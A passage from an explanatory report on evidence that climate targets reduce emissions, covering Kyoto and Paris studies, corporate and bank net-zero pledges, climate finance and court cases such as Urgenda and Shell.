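| Aichele and Felbermayr | Countries without targets, using court membership as an instrument | 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | A separate mix of countries or US states for each country | No lasting reduction |
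| Maamoun | A projected path for the whole group | 7% lower |
| de Silva and Tenreyro | Reweighted countries that did not sign | 34% lower |

The collapse of Soviet-era industry probably accounts for part of the difference. Almer and Winkler left out eastern Europe and suspect that including it inflated the earlier estimates. Aichele and Felbermayr's results give this some support, since they no longer found a measurable effect of Kyoto on domestic emissions when they dropped the eight ex-communist countries. But they argue that most of the restructuring was over by 1995, when their data begin, and the smaller sample also makes any effect harder to detect. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso are more exposed to the problem because their data start in 1992, when many of the old factories were still closing, so emissions from the last years of that industry raise only their average for the years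 before ratification.

A treaty can also change emissions in the comparison countries, which biases estimates of its effect. Isaksen (2018), who studied earlier treaties on air pollution, warns of such spillovers. Suppose a steelworks that emits a million tonnes a year moves from a country with a Kyoto target to one without. Emissions fall by a million tonnes in the first country and rise by a million in the second, so the gap between them grows by two million tonnes although world emissions haven't changed. When rich countries met their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, they lowered emissions in the comparison group, which would make the treaty look less effective.

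The United States, the largest rich emitter, never ratified Kyoto, so it is in the comparison group. It is the obvious match for Europe or Canada. In the version of Almer and Winkler's analysis that builds each country's stand-in from other countries, the United States makes up 56% of Germany's and 79% of Norway's. The results therefore depend heavily on American emissions, which fell after 2007 because of the recession and because cheap gas began to replace coal. That fall made the countries with Kyoto targets look worse by comparison.

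Governments may act before a treaty binds them, so the start date a study uses can affect its results. De Silva and Tenreyro found that emissions in Kyoto countries were already lower the year before the protocol took effect. They attribute this to governments having known their targets since 1997, but a trend unrelated to the treaty could also explain it. When Aichele and Felbermayr moved the start of Kyoto to 2005, the estimated cut in domestic emissions stayed at about 6%, but the rise in net carbon imports halved to 8 percentage points. Their data end in 2007, a year before emissions began to count towards the targets.

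*Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Time-Varying Individual Effects* (2018) used data from 106 countries to estimate when the relationship between emissions and factors such as energy use shifted. It found shifts in 1997, 2004 and 2007, and linked all three to steps in the Kyoto process. This is weak evidence because the process had a milestone every few years, so almost any date would fall near one, and because the method looks for shifts across all the countries together, including those without targets.

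### Paris has almost no outsiders

The Paris Agreement is much harder to test because nearly every country joined. In de Silva and Tenreyro's sample, 176 of 186 countries had signed, which leaves ten for comparison. They found no significant effect, but their data end only two years after the agreement came into force. Their central estimate is that signing raised emissions by about 8%, with a margin of error that runs from a cut of about 15% to a rise of about 37%. Even if Paris had cut emissions by twice as much as most studies estimate Kyoto did, this test would not have detected it.

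Later studies have not solved the problem. *Heterogeneous impacts of climate agreements* compares groups of countries from 1990 to 2020. It finds steady progress in the EU and the OECD, while large emerging economies such as China and India lowered their emission intensity but emitted more in total. These groups were already on different paths before Paris, and the pandemic affected the data for 2020. *Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (Al Mamun, Ehsanullah and colleagues, 2025) covers 106 middle-income countries. Almost all such countries belong to the agreement, so there is no real group of non-members to compare them with. Comparing countries with their own past has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies by Raftery's team and Pielke.

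Some researchers compare firms instead. De Silva and Tenreyro cite work by Ramadorai and Zeni, who found that the announcement of the Paris agreement affected efforts to cut emissions among listed North American companies. *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025) finds that Paris lowered the returns on green European stocks in the first quarter of 2016. The paper interprets this as investors reassessing the trade-off between profit and environmental commitment in response to a credible policy signal. But green stocks should have gained if investors had expected governments to penalise polluters, so the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Paris steered money towards clean firms. It is also not direct evidence about emissions.

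The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2026 leaves a large emitter outside the treaty, but it won't provide a clean test of the treaty's effect because the same government is also dismantling domestic climate policy. Nobody can separate the effects of the two using one country's emissions.

### What would settle the question

Most of the data needed for Kyoto already exist. One team could apply all of these methods to the same countries for the full 2008–2012 period, with and without eastern Europe, and measure both domestic emissions and carbon footprints. A reduction of around 7% would be much harder to dismiss if it still appeared after excluding the ex-communist countries and comparing the rest with rich countries whose emissions had followed similar trends before 1997. If it disappeared, the evidence that Kyoto reduced emissions would rest mostly on the decline of Soviet-era industry.

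Researchers could also make more use of differences in how strict the targets were. EU members divided their joint 8% cut unevenly, from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% increase for Portugal. If the targets reduced emissions, countries with stricter targets should have ended up further below their forecast emissions. The forecasts would have to predate the deal, because governments gave the loosest targets to poorer members whose economies they expected to grow.

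The same approach could work for Paris if independent forecasters published emissions projections for each country before governments announced their next targets. Researchers could later correct the projections for surprises in economic growth and technology prices, then check whether emissions fell further below them in countries with stricter targets. Even then, governments that set strict targets may have been determined to cut emissions anyway. It would help to study countries where a very close election or parliamentary vote decided whether the target was strengthened, since chance plays a large part in such results, but there may be too few of these cases.

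Comparisons between countries always miss effects that reach every country. If climate targets helped make solar panels cheap, for example, countries without targets could buy the panels too, and their emissions would also fall. Almer and Winkler note that measuring such effects would take a "twin Earth" identical to ours except for the treaty.

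## Whether companies, banks and donor governments kept their targets

Researchers can compare companies and banks that set climate targets with the many that didn't, which they can't easily do for countries because almost all of them joined the Paris Agreement. Most of these corporate targets are voluntary, and firms that miss them face little penalty apart from the occasional lawsuit, so the targets are a good test of what a declaration does by itself.

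### Company targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had reported an emissions target ending in 2020 to the disclosure organisation CDP. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world total.

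Of these firms, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The other 320 kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target before the results for its final year came in. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later year, while others seem to have dropped it as they fell behind. Where the missing target was for total emissions, the researchers could calculate the result from the firm's own figures, and 63% of those firms would have missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 firms missed their targets in all, more than three times as many as reported it. But the 320 firms had cut their emissions about as much, on average, as the firms that met their targets.

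Health care, finance, property and information technology had the best records, and none of these industries emits much. Only two energy companies reported that they had missed their targets, but about 39% let theirs disappear, the highest share of any industry.

The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 firms, and only 26 acknowledged missing the target. The media covered only three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all already admitted them in their own reports. Share prices didn't react measurably when the results came out. Firms that failed saw no significant worsening in press sentiment or environmental ratings compared with firms that succeeded, and no increase in shareholder proposals about the environment. Yet ratings and press sentiment had improved when firms first announced these targets.

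Publicity might change this. In the days around news stories about their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Many things can move a share price in two weeks, so these two cases prove little. If the pattern is real, companies that admit missing a target fare worse than those that silently drop one, because the researchers found no news coverage of the 320 targets that disappeared.

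In countries that require environmental disclosure, 57% of firms met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mostly because more targets vanished. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. Another possible explanation is that firms' claims of success, which they report to CDP themselves, are less reliable where no law governs disclosure.

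As with Kyoto, the 633 successes don't show that the targets had an effect, and firms with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than other firms reporting to CDP.

### Outside checks and the oil companies

Many firms now submit their targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether the targets are in line with the Paris temperature goal. A company signs a letter of commitment and then has 24 months to develop and submit a target. By early 2026 the initiative had approved targets from more than 10,000 companies, which account for about 41% of the world's stock market value. The approval covers how ambitious a target is, not whether the company meets it.

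Firms with externally approved targets have a somewhat better record. *Science-based targets: on target?* (Giesekam, Norman and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the early adopters' targets were on track, although just under half of the firms were behind on at least one. Firms that volunteer for outside scrutiny probably expect to pass it, so their progress may be due more to which firms applied than to any effect of approval.

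Oil companies have had more to lose from keeping their targets than office-based firms, which can often meet theirs cheaply by saving electricity or buying renewable power. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, an unusually deep promise because it meant giving up profitable sales while rivals kept theirs. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up prices and profits, and two years later it planned to increase output instead. In 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 target for emissions per unit of energy sold and dropped the one for 2035.

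### Testing banks' pledges on their loans

Banks could in principle do more than any single firm, because they decide which firms get credit. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group launched in 2021, asked its members to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set 2030 targets for some of the most polluting sectors it lent to.

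In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) tested whether members then lent differently. They used the European Central Bank's credit register, which covers almost all lending to firms in the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in it, 34 had joined the alliance. These were mostly very large banks, and together they did over 60% of European bank lending. They lent a larger share of their money to mining (which here includes oil and gas) than other banks did.

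Lending to a steelmaker can fall because its bank wants to get out of steel, or because the steelmaker needs less money. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at firms that borrow from more than one bank. If a steelmaker's loans from an alliance member shrink while its loans from a non-member hold steady, a change in its overall need for credit can't be the reason. The member might be lending less to everyone, though, so the researchers also allow for changes in its lending to sectors it hasn't targeted. Their model is:

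log of lending = usual level for this bank and firm + firm's borrowing that year + bank's lending that year + β × (1 if the bank has joined and has targeted the firm's sector, otherwise 0)

The last term measures the effect of joining. If the pledges worked by getting banks to withdraw from polluting sectors, β should be clearly negative. The estimate was about +1.2%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, from a cut of 2.7% to a rise of 5.2%. This rules out a cut of 5 or 10%. The test uses 2.5 million observations from 302 banks. A small study could also have found an effect near zero, but its interval would have been too wide to exclude a large one.

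A cut of 2.7% is small for a serious withdrawal. A bank that planned to halve its lending to a sector in equal yearly steps between 2021 and 2030 would have cut it by about 11% by 2023, when the data end.

The study's other estimates vary a lot in precision.

| Outcome after a bank joined the alliance | Central estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to firms in targeted sectors | 1.2% higher | 2.7% lower to 5.2% higher |
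| Lending to mining firms in the euro area | 0.9% lower | 12.5% lower to 12.2% higher |
| Lending to mining worldwide | 17% higher | 4% lower to 43% higher |
| Finance for renewable power projects | 9% higher | 27% lower to 62% higher |
| Emissions of the bank's borrowers | 1.4% lower | 7% lower to 5% higher |

Sastry and colleagues write that their estimates "rule out even moderate-sized effects". That is fair for lending to targeted sectors and for mining worldwide, but not for renewable finance and emissions, the last two rows. The test might have missed a 50% rise in members' renewable finance. The emissions estimate comes from 844 firms in the EU's carbon market, and its range just includes a 7% cut. A cut that size would be worthwhile, since it is about the size of the effect most studies attribute to Kyoto.

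The remaining results provide little evidence that the pledges worked. Members became about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to new firms in the sectors they had targeted, and only about 1 point more likely to stop lending to existing borrowers. Their borrowers were no more likely to set emissions targets. The banks themselves benefited, as their overall rating from the ratings company MSCI rose by more than half a notch on average. The main caveat is that most members had joined only about two years before the data end, and persuading a steelmaker to replace a furnace takes longer than that.

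### Evidence that some pledges did matter

A comparison between members and non-members also misses any change that both groups made. In another version of the study, Sastry and colleagues report that banks reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but that their lending changed no differently from that of banks without commitments. Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, found a similar pattern among 59 banking groups that make nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans, which are large loans shared among several banks. Between 2015 and 2022 these banks shifted away from high-emission sectors, whether or not they had signed one of three earlier climate initiatives. This fits the view that targets follow existing trends.

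*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2026) reached a different conclusion about an earlier group of banks that committed to SBTi targets between 2015 and 2018. Among firms that already borrowed from those banks, higher direct emissions led to less credit. An increase of one standard deviation in emissions went with a fall of about 5.5% in a firm's total debt. In comparisons of different banks lending to the same firm at the same time, the committed banks took part in fewer loans to high emitters. The firms couldn't fully replace the money, so they invested less and shrank.

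But the firms' emissions did not fall. Kacperczyk and Peydró think the firms responded by dropping their less profitable or longer-term investments instead of paying for emissions cuts. Their environmental ratings still improved, mostly because they disclosed and communicated more. The better ratings don't seem to have influenced the committed banks, which kept reducing their lending to these firms.

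Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that early commitments were more credible than later ones, which banks made when nearly everyone was making them. That is plausible, but the banks that signed first may have already decided to lend less to polluters, in which case the pledge did not cause them to lend less.

The most favourable evidence comes from poorer countries. *Walking the Talk* (2025) draws on surveys of 644 bank executives in 33 low- and middle-income countries and of 4,719 firms. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than other banks, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. However, the survey measures whether firms invest, not how much they emit, and these banks may simply attract customers who already favour green investment. Outside finance and expertise may still be scarcer in these countries than in Europe, so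 a committed bank could make more difference there.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but it had no clear penalty for a bank that reported and missed its targets. Membership brought a better rating and had few drawbacks until American politicians started to create them.

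Banking Dive reports that fourteen Republican state attorneys general began investigating the alliance in late 2022 over allegations that its members were denying credit to oil companies. Texas could act more directly, under a 2021 law that bars companies that "boycott" fossil fuels from larger state and local government contracts. The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group* reports that the state's attorney general put several members under review in October 2023. He banned Barclays three months later, saying it had refused to answer questions about its commitments. Wells Fargo left the alliance in December 2024, and Texas cleared it that month to continue underwriting public bonds.

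Republicans in Congress accused the financial alliances of acting as a "cartel", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero*. A bank that stops lending to an oil company on its own loses the business to a rival, so it has good reason to want its rivals to make the same promise. But competitors who agree to withhold credit from an industry may be breaking competition law. Evidence from the European credit register suggests there was no boycott in Europe, since alliance members hadn't withdrawn credit from polluting sectors any more than other banks had.

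The six largest US banks left the alliance between December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and Canada's six largest followed within weeks (ESG Dive, 2025). None of the US banks named political pressure as the reason (BusinessWorld, *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*), but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the banks wanted to protect themselves from it. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was more open when it left a sister alliance, telling clients that membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials".

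Earlier exits also contributed to the later ones. Executives at European banks had valued the alliance partly for its access to other banks, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and each departure reduced that benefit. HSBC left in July 2025. Barclays followed in August, saying that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", as Argus Media reports. UBS left within days of Barclays.

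In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its members by dropping the requirement to align with 1.5°C. The change didn't stop large banks from leaving, and it lost the support of the Dutch bank Triodos, which wanted stricter rules and left too. In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman (2025), wrote that "when the promises threaten to bite, ambition collapses". Jessop (2025) reports in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* that the remaining members voted to close the alliance, which stopped operating on 3 October. Its guidance on setting targets is still available. The alliance for asset managers survived, but Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that it no longer asks members to commit to net zero by 2050.

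It's hard to tell whether the alliance's closure changed lending. Campaign groups count $906 billion of fossil fuel financing by the 65 largest banks in 2025, 8% more than in 2024 (ESG Dive, 2026). JPMorgan, which had left the alliance, increased its financing by 12.5%. But BMO, a Canadian bank that had also left, made the largest cut, and UBS and Barclays made large cuts too. Banks had also collectively increased their fossil fuel financing while the alliance existed, according to Energy Connects' *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025).

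The end of the alliance probably did more damage to the targets themselves. The Canadian banks RBC and Scotiabank have dropped their 2030 targets, and Scotiabank has also dropped its 2050 net-zero target. Other banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank, said in August 2025 that they were keeping theirs. The EU has written net zero into law, so its banks face less political risk for keeping a target than American banks do.

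### The $100 billion promise

At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. They later extended the promise to 2025. They never agreed how much each country would pay, so, as with the temperature goal, each could blame the others when the total fell short.

Climate finance from developed countries was about $83 billion in 2020, short of the $100 billion goal. It first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. The OECD had earlier forecast that finance would not reach the 2022 level until 2025. It plans to publish its final report on the goal, covering 2025, in 2027.

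These totals depend on what counts. The OECD includes public grants and loans, money that passes through development banks, and private investment that public money helped to attract. It counts loans at their full value. If a government lends $100 million for a solar farm and gets it all back with a little interest, the whole $100 million still counts towards the goal. The government may have given up only a small part of that sum compared with lending at market rates. Loans make up most of the public finance, and Eurodad objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that they add to poor countries' debts.

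Climate finance also goes mostly to countries that can borrow. Low-income countries received 7% of the total in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. OECD figures show that the amount they received fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, even though the total grew by more than $20 billion.

Donors eventually kept their promise by the OECD's count, but the promise's effect is much less certain. A government can label a loan for a railway it already planned to finance as climate finance, and move closer to the goal without spending anything extra. Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* reports campaigners' concern that donors are increasingly repackaging money from shrinking aid budgets.

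In Baku in 2024, governments agreed a new climate finance goal for 2026 to 2035, with rich countries taking the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. To reach that at a steady rate from its 2024 level, the total has to rise by about 7.4% a year. It rose by 15% in 2023 but by only 3% in 2024, and several large donors have since been cutting aid. The goal is easier to reach than it looks, because governments may count all of the multilateral development banks' climate finance, including the part that developing countries' own contributions support. But $300 billion is still well below the costed needs in developing countries' climate plans. The first official progress report is due in 2028, according to IISD's *USD 100 billion climate finance goal exceeded for 3 years* (2026).

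### What targets can claim of clean energy investment

The International Energy Agency's figure of about $2.2 trillion for clean energy investment in 2025 includes power grids, storage, nuclear plants and efficiency as well as renewables. Nobody can say exactly what share of it is due to targets, but the evidence on banks and donors narrows the possible range.

Donor finance can directly explain only a little. Even if all of it except the $34.7 billion that went to adaptation in 2024 had paid for clean energy, it would come to less than 5% of the total. Bank pledges probably explain little too. Members of the banking alliance financed fewer renewable projects in the euro area than non-members, and their financing did not clearly accelerate after they joined. Company targets may do more when a firm signs a long contract to buy wind or solar power, because the developer can use the contract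 to get a loan, though some of those projects would have found other buyers.

That leaves costs and government policy. Lisa Sachs, who heads Columbia University's Center on Sustainable Investment, told Bloomberg that financial institutions "follow markets — they don't create them". The timing of investment in the United States supports her view. The government set its 2030 emissions target in April 2021, but the rush to build battery and solar factories came after Congress passed large tax credits in August 2022. The target may have helped to produce the tax credits, but the law's supporters also wanted manufacturing jobs and less dependence on China.

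China matters most because it accounts for almost a third of clean energy investment. In 2020 it set a target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030. It passed that level in 2024, six years early, so the target can't have been what kept it building. By then cheap panels, local governments eager for factories and a national push for energy security were driving most of the construction. The target may have mattered more in 2020, when it signalled to manufacturers and provincial officials that Beijing would keep buying.

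## What courts have done with climate targets

Governments face no penalty for missing their Paris pledges, and companies usually face none for dropping their targets. Campaigners have therefore asked judges to make targets binding. They have won some famous cases, but emissions cuts that clearly resulted are hard to find.

A national law with a number in it makes a judge's job fairly easy. Under the UK's Climate Change Act, for example, the High Court only had to compare the government's plans with the carbon budgets. Where no such law exists, or where claimants think its target is too weak, a case usually needs three steps:

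1. The claimants identify a general duty. It may come from human rights, such as the right to life, or from the duty of care, the private-law rule against carelessly harming others.
2. They find a number that gives the duty some content. The right to life doesn't specify how many tonnes a country may emit, so claimants turn to a temperature goal, a scientific scenario or the government's own promises.
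3. They ask for an order to adopt a stronger target or to meet an existing one.

The second step is the hardest, because judges have to decide how much of a shared temperature goal the country or company being sued is responsible for.

| Case | Source of the duty | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda v. Netherlands (2015–2019) | Duty of care, then human rights | Cuts of 25–40% by rich countries | Cut emissions 25% by 2020 |
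| Neubauer v. Germany (2021) | Constitution | National carbon budget | Set out cuts after 2030 |
| KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024) | Human rights | 1.5°C, with no national figure | Violation found, remedy left to Switzerland |
| Milieudefensie v. Shell (appeal, 2024) | Duty of care | None that fitted one company | No order |
| Bonaire v. Netherlands (2026) | Human rights | 1.5°C and a fair contribution | Strengthen policy, plan for adaptation |

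### The Dutch order to cut emissions by 25%

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch government in 2013 and won in 2015. The first court based its ruling on the government's duty of care. Higher courts upheld the ruling in 2018 and 2019, but relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and to private and family life.

In 2007 the IPCC reported that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 25–40% between 1990 and 2020 for a reasonable chance of keeping warming within 2°C. The Dutch government had once aimed for 30%, but by 2015 it was heading for 17% at most. Dutch judges ordered a cut of at least 25%, the bottom of the IPCC's range, and let the government choose how to achieve it.

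The government was slow to act. It appealed twice, and its most visible step before the final ruling was deciding to close an Amsterdam coal plant by the end of 2019. Ministers presented further measures in April 2020, with eight months left. By then the Dutch agency PBL expected the country to reach 25% that year solely because of outside factors such as the mild winter and the coronavirus, according to NL Times' *Gov't ready to slash CO2 emissions; Activists criticize nitrogen plan* (2020).

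Emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below their 1990 level, so the government narrowly complied with the order. The country emitted about 164 million tonnes, and the order allowed 165.4 million. Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda target* (2022) gives the first estimate of the reduction, from March 2021, as 24.5%, short of the required 25%. Better data later raised the estimate by one percentage point, twice the margin by which the government finally met the target.

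The pandemic reduced emissions enough to decide whether the country met its target. Emissions fell by 16 million tonnes in 2020, according to the data firm Enerdata. About 9 million of that came from burning less coal for electricity and 4.5 million from transport, as people followed advice to stay at home. If transport emissions hadn't fallen, the total cut would have been about 23.5%. Even if the pandemic caused only a third of the fall in transport emissions, the country would have missed the target without it. The year was also warm, which reduced demand for heating. Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the government had met the target mostly by coincidence, "not because of policy", in NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*.

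Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022) reports that emissions from Dutch coal power fell by 80% between 2015 and 2020. The Urgenda lawsuit put pressure on the government to close coal plants, but cheap gas and more expensive EU carbon permits were also reducing coal use. Some of the cuts may have been offset elsewhere in the EU, where other plants could use the permits that Dutch plants no longer needed.

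An official forecast gives a rough idea of how much the order achieved. In 2017 the government's forecasters expected a 23% cut by 2020, with a range of 19–27%. The actual cut was 2.5 percentage points larger, or about 5.5 million tonnes, and the fall in transport emissions could account for most of the difference. The order's full effect could be close to zero, or it could be larger than this difference, because the forecast already included policies that the first ruling may have prompted.

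The 25% minimum also applied in later years. The country just missed it in 2021, with a 24.9% cut, then reached 32% in 2022, mainly because people used less gas, as NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023) reports. By 2025 the cut had grown to 36%, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (2026). Emissions rose by 0.8% that year, and meeting the Dutch Climate Act's target of 55% by 2030 would now take cuts of almost 7% a year.

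### Rulings that left the number to governments

In March 2021, in a case brought by young activists, Germany's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to set out emissions cuts for after 2030, without choosing a percentage itself. It accepted the existing target of a 55% cut by 2030 but objected that the 2019 climate law gave too little detail about later cuts. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of a global effort to limit warming to 1.75°C. The law would have let the country emit most of that by 2030. The judges reasoned that the next generation would then face drastic limits on its freedom, since almost everything people do still causes emissions.

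Parliament went further than the ruling required. Within months it raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The ruling probably explains the speed, but it explains less of the 65% target, because the EU had raised its own 2030 target a few months earlier and Germany would have had to follow. The Greens were also leading some polls before that September's election.

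Setzer and Higham, of the Grantham Research Institute in London, describe a close parallel from South Korea in *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (2026). In August 2024 the Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law unfairly burdened later generations because it had no targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges saw no established method for calculating the minimum emissions cut, so they told parliament to set the targets by the end of February 2026. Parliament missed the deadline. The government set a separate target for 2035, a 53–61% cut from 2018 levels, and a lawyer for the young claimants thinks that target would have been weaker without the ruling.

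In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, which argued that heatwaves put its members at particular risk. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had no national carbon budget or equivalent and had missed an earlier target. It held that governments must set such a budget and adopt targets consistent with 1.5°C, but it didn't calculate a figure for Switzerland.

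In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the judges of activism and declared that the country was already doing enough. The government took much the same position that August, pointing to a newly revised climate law. A committee of European governments supervises compliance with the court's judgments, and in March 2025 it asked Switzerland for more evidence. The committee can repeat such requests but can't impose fines.

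### Whether one company owes a percentage

Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell under the duty of care. In 2021 a district court ordered the company to cut its emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The 45% came from scenarios for the world as a whole.

Appeal judges threw out the order in November 2024. They agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine by what percentage, Insurance Journal reports. They considered the global averages too general to apply to a single company, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. For example, a company that sells gas to a customer who used to burn coal can raise its own emissions while reducing global emissions. The judges also doubted that an order would work, because Shell could comply by ending its resale of other producers' fuel,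 which competitors would then sell instead. This leakage argument is strong for fuel that Shell only trades, but weaker for new oil fields, since leaving oil in the ground should raise prices and reduce consumption at least a little.

The 2021 order was enforceable while Shell appealed. Shell still weakened its own 2030 target in March 2024, so the order doesn't seem to have constrained its plans much.

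The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). The court's legal advisers will publish an opinion before the court rules. The claimants expect the opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027, though Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) says the ruling could come as late as the third quarter. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) says the group has also filed a second case, which demands that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas fields. Judges could grant that demand without deciding the percentage by which Shell must cut emissions.

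According to Setzer, Higham and Chan (2026), no case seeking to change a company's overall emissions, or to make it pay for its contribution to global warming, has yet succeeded on both the law and the facts. But judges increasingly let such cases proceed. Since 2020, they have allowed half of the 30 cases that reached a significant ruling on whether they could go ahead.

### The International Court of Justice on 1.5°C

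In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires governments to do about climate change. The opinion binds nobody directly, but it interprets binding treaties.

The judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the Paris Agreement's primary goal because governments had agreed on it at later summits. They also found limits on what a government can put in its NDC. Each plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of achieving the goal. A government breaks the law if it fails to make the effort that its means and responsibilities demand, but missing its target is not in itself a breach.

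This gives the Paris pledges more legal weight than the treaty's wording suggests. Current plans together would lead to well over 2°C of warming, but the opinion contains no formula for setting each country's share and deciding whose plan is too weak. The timing is also awkward, because UNEP's latest benchmark for 1.5°C assumes that warming will exceed that level first.

On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against. The resolution creates no penalties, but it asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance and puts the subject on the next session's agenda.

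National judges had already begun to use the opinion. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court found that national policy did not make a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that the government had discriminated against the islanders by failing to protect them adequately from climate change. It ordered the government to align its policy with international standards and to carry out an adaptation plan for the island by 2030.

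The judges said that a rich country must make greater efforts than an average one, but not necessarily by setting a higher domestic target. The government could instead help other countries cut emissions. The government has appealed. If the ruling stands, it will require more effort without specifying how much, which makes it harder to enforce than Urgenda's 25%.

### Why the EU's own target escaped review

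The EU's target is to cut net emissions by 55% between 1990 and 2030. Two campaign networks argued that this was too weak, but they couldn't easily challenge the law that contains the target. EU courts require private claimants to show that a law affects them individually, which is difficult because climate change affects everyone. The networks instead asked the European Commission to review a decision that divides part of the cut among member states.

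The Commission refused, and on 2 September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026) explains that the Commission must apply the targets legislators set and can't substitute its own. The judges didn't consider whether 55% was enough. The claimants had argued that the EU's targets were consistent with 3°C of warming, and CAN Europe's *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case* (2026) emphasises that the Commission didn't contest this. But the Commission didn't concede the point either, since it could win without discussing it.

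In *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholars Christina Eckes and Maiju Mähönen accept the court's reasoning but worry about the gap it leaves. A national court could still refer the question to EU judges, and claimants could try to raise it indirectly in another EU case, but neither route is reliable. The EU's new target for 2040 may be just as hard to challenge. It sets a 90% cut, of which up to five percentage points can come from credits bought abroad. The EU's scientific advisers had recommended domestic cuts of 90–95%.

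### More cases, and more opposition

Claimants filed 249 new climate cases in 2025, bringing the total since 1986 to more than 3,600, of which 2,078 are from the United States. Most climate cases have nothing to do with national targets. Setzer and Higham count at least 163 cases since 2015 that challenge a government's overall climate policy, and 49 of these have reached a country's highest court. Claimants won 18 and lost 31, so the well-known victories are not typical.

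Around 12% of the new cases aim to prevent or undo climate action, and 27 of those 31 cases are in the United States. The federal government has sued New York and Vermont over laws that would make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. A North Dakota jury awarded a pipeline company $667 million against Greenpeace over the group's support for protests, and a judge later cut the award by about half. American lawmakers, New Zealand's government and the German state of Bavaria have also proposed laws to shield companies from climate claims.

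Campaigners now put much of their effort into defending existing climate policy. About a fifth of American climate cases filed in 2025 oppose the removal of climate rules or funding. Several more recent cases challenge the government's decision in February 2026 to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, a finding that was the basis for much of federal climate regulation.

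### Has anyone measured an effect on emissions?

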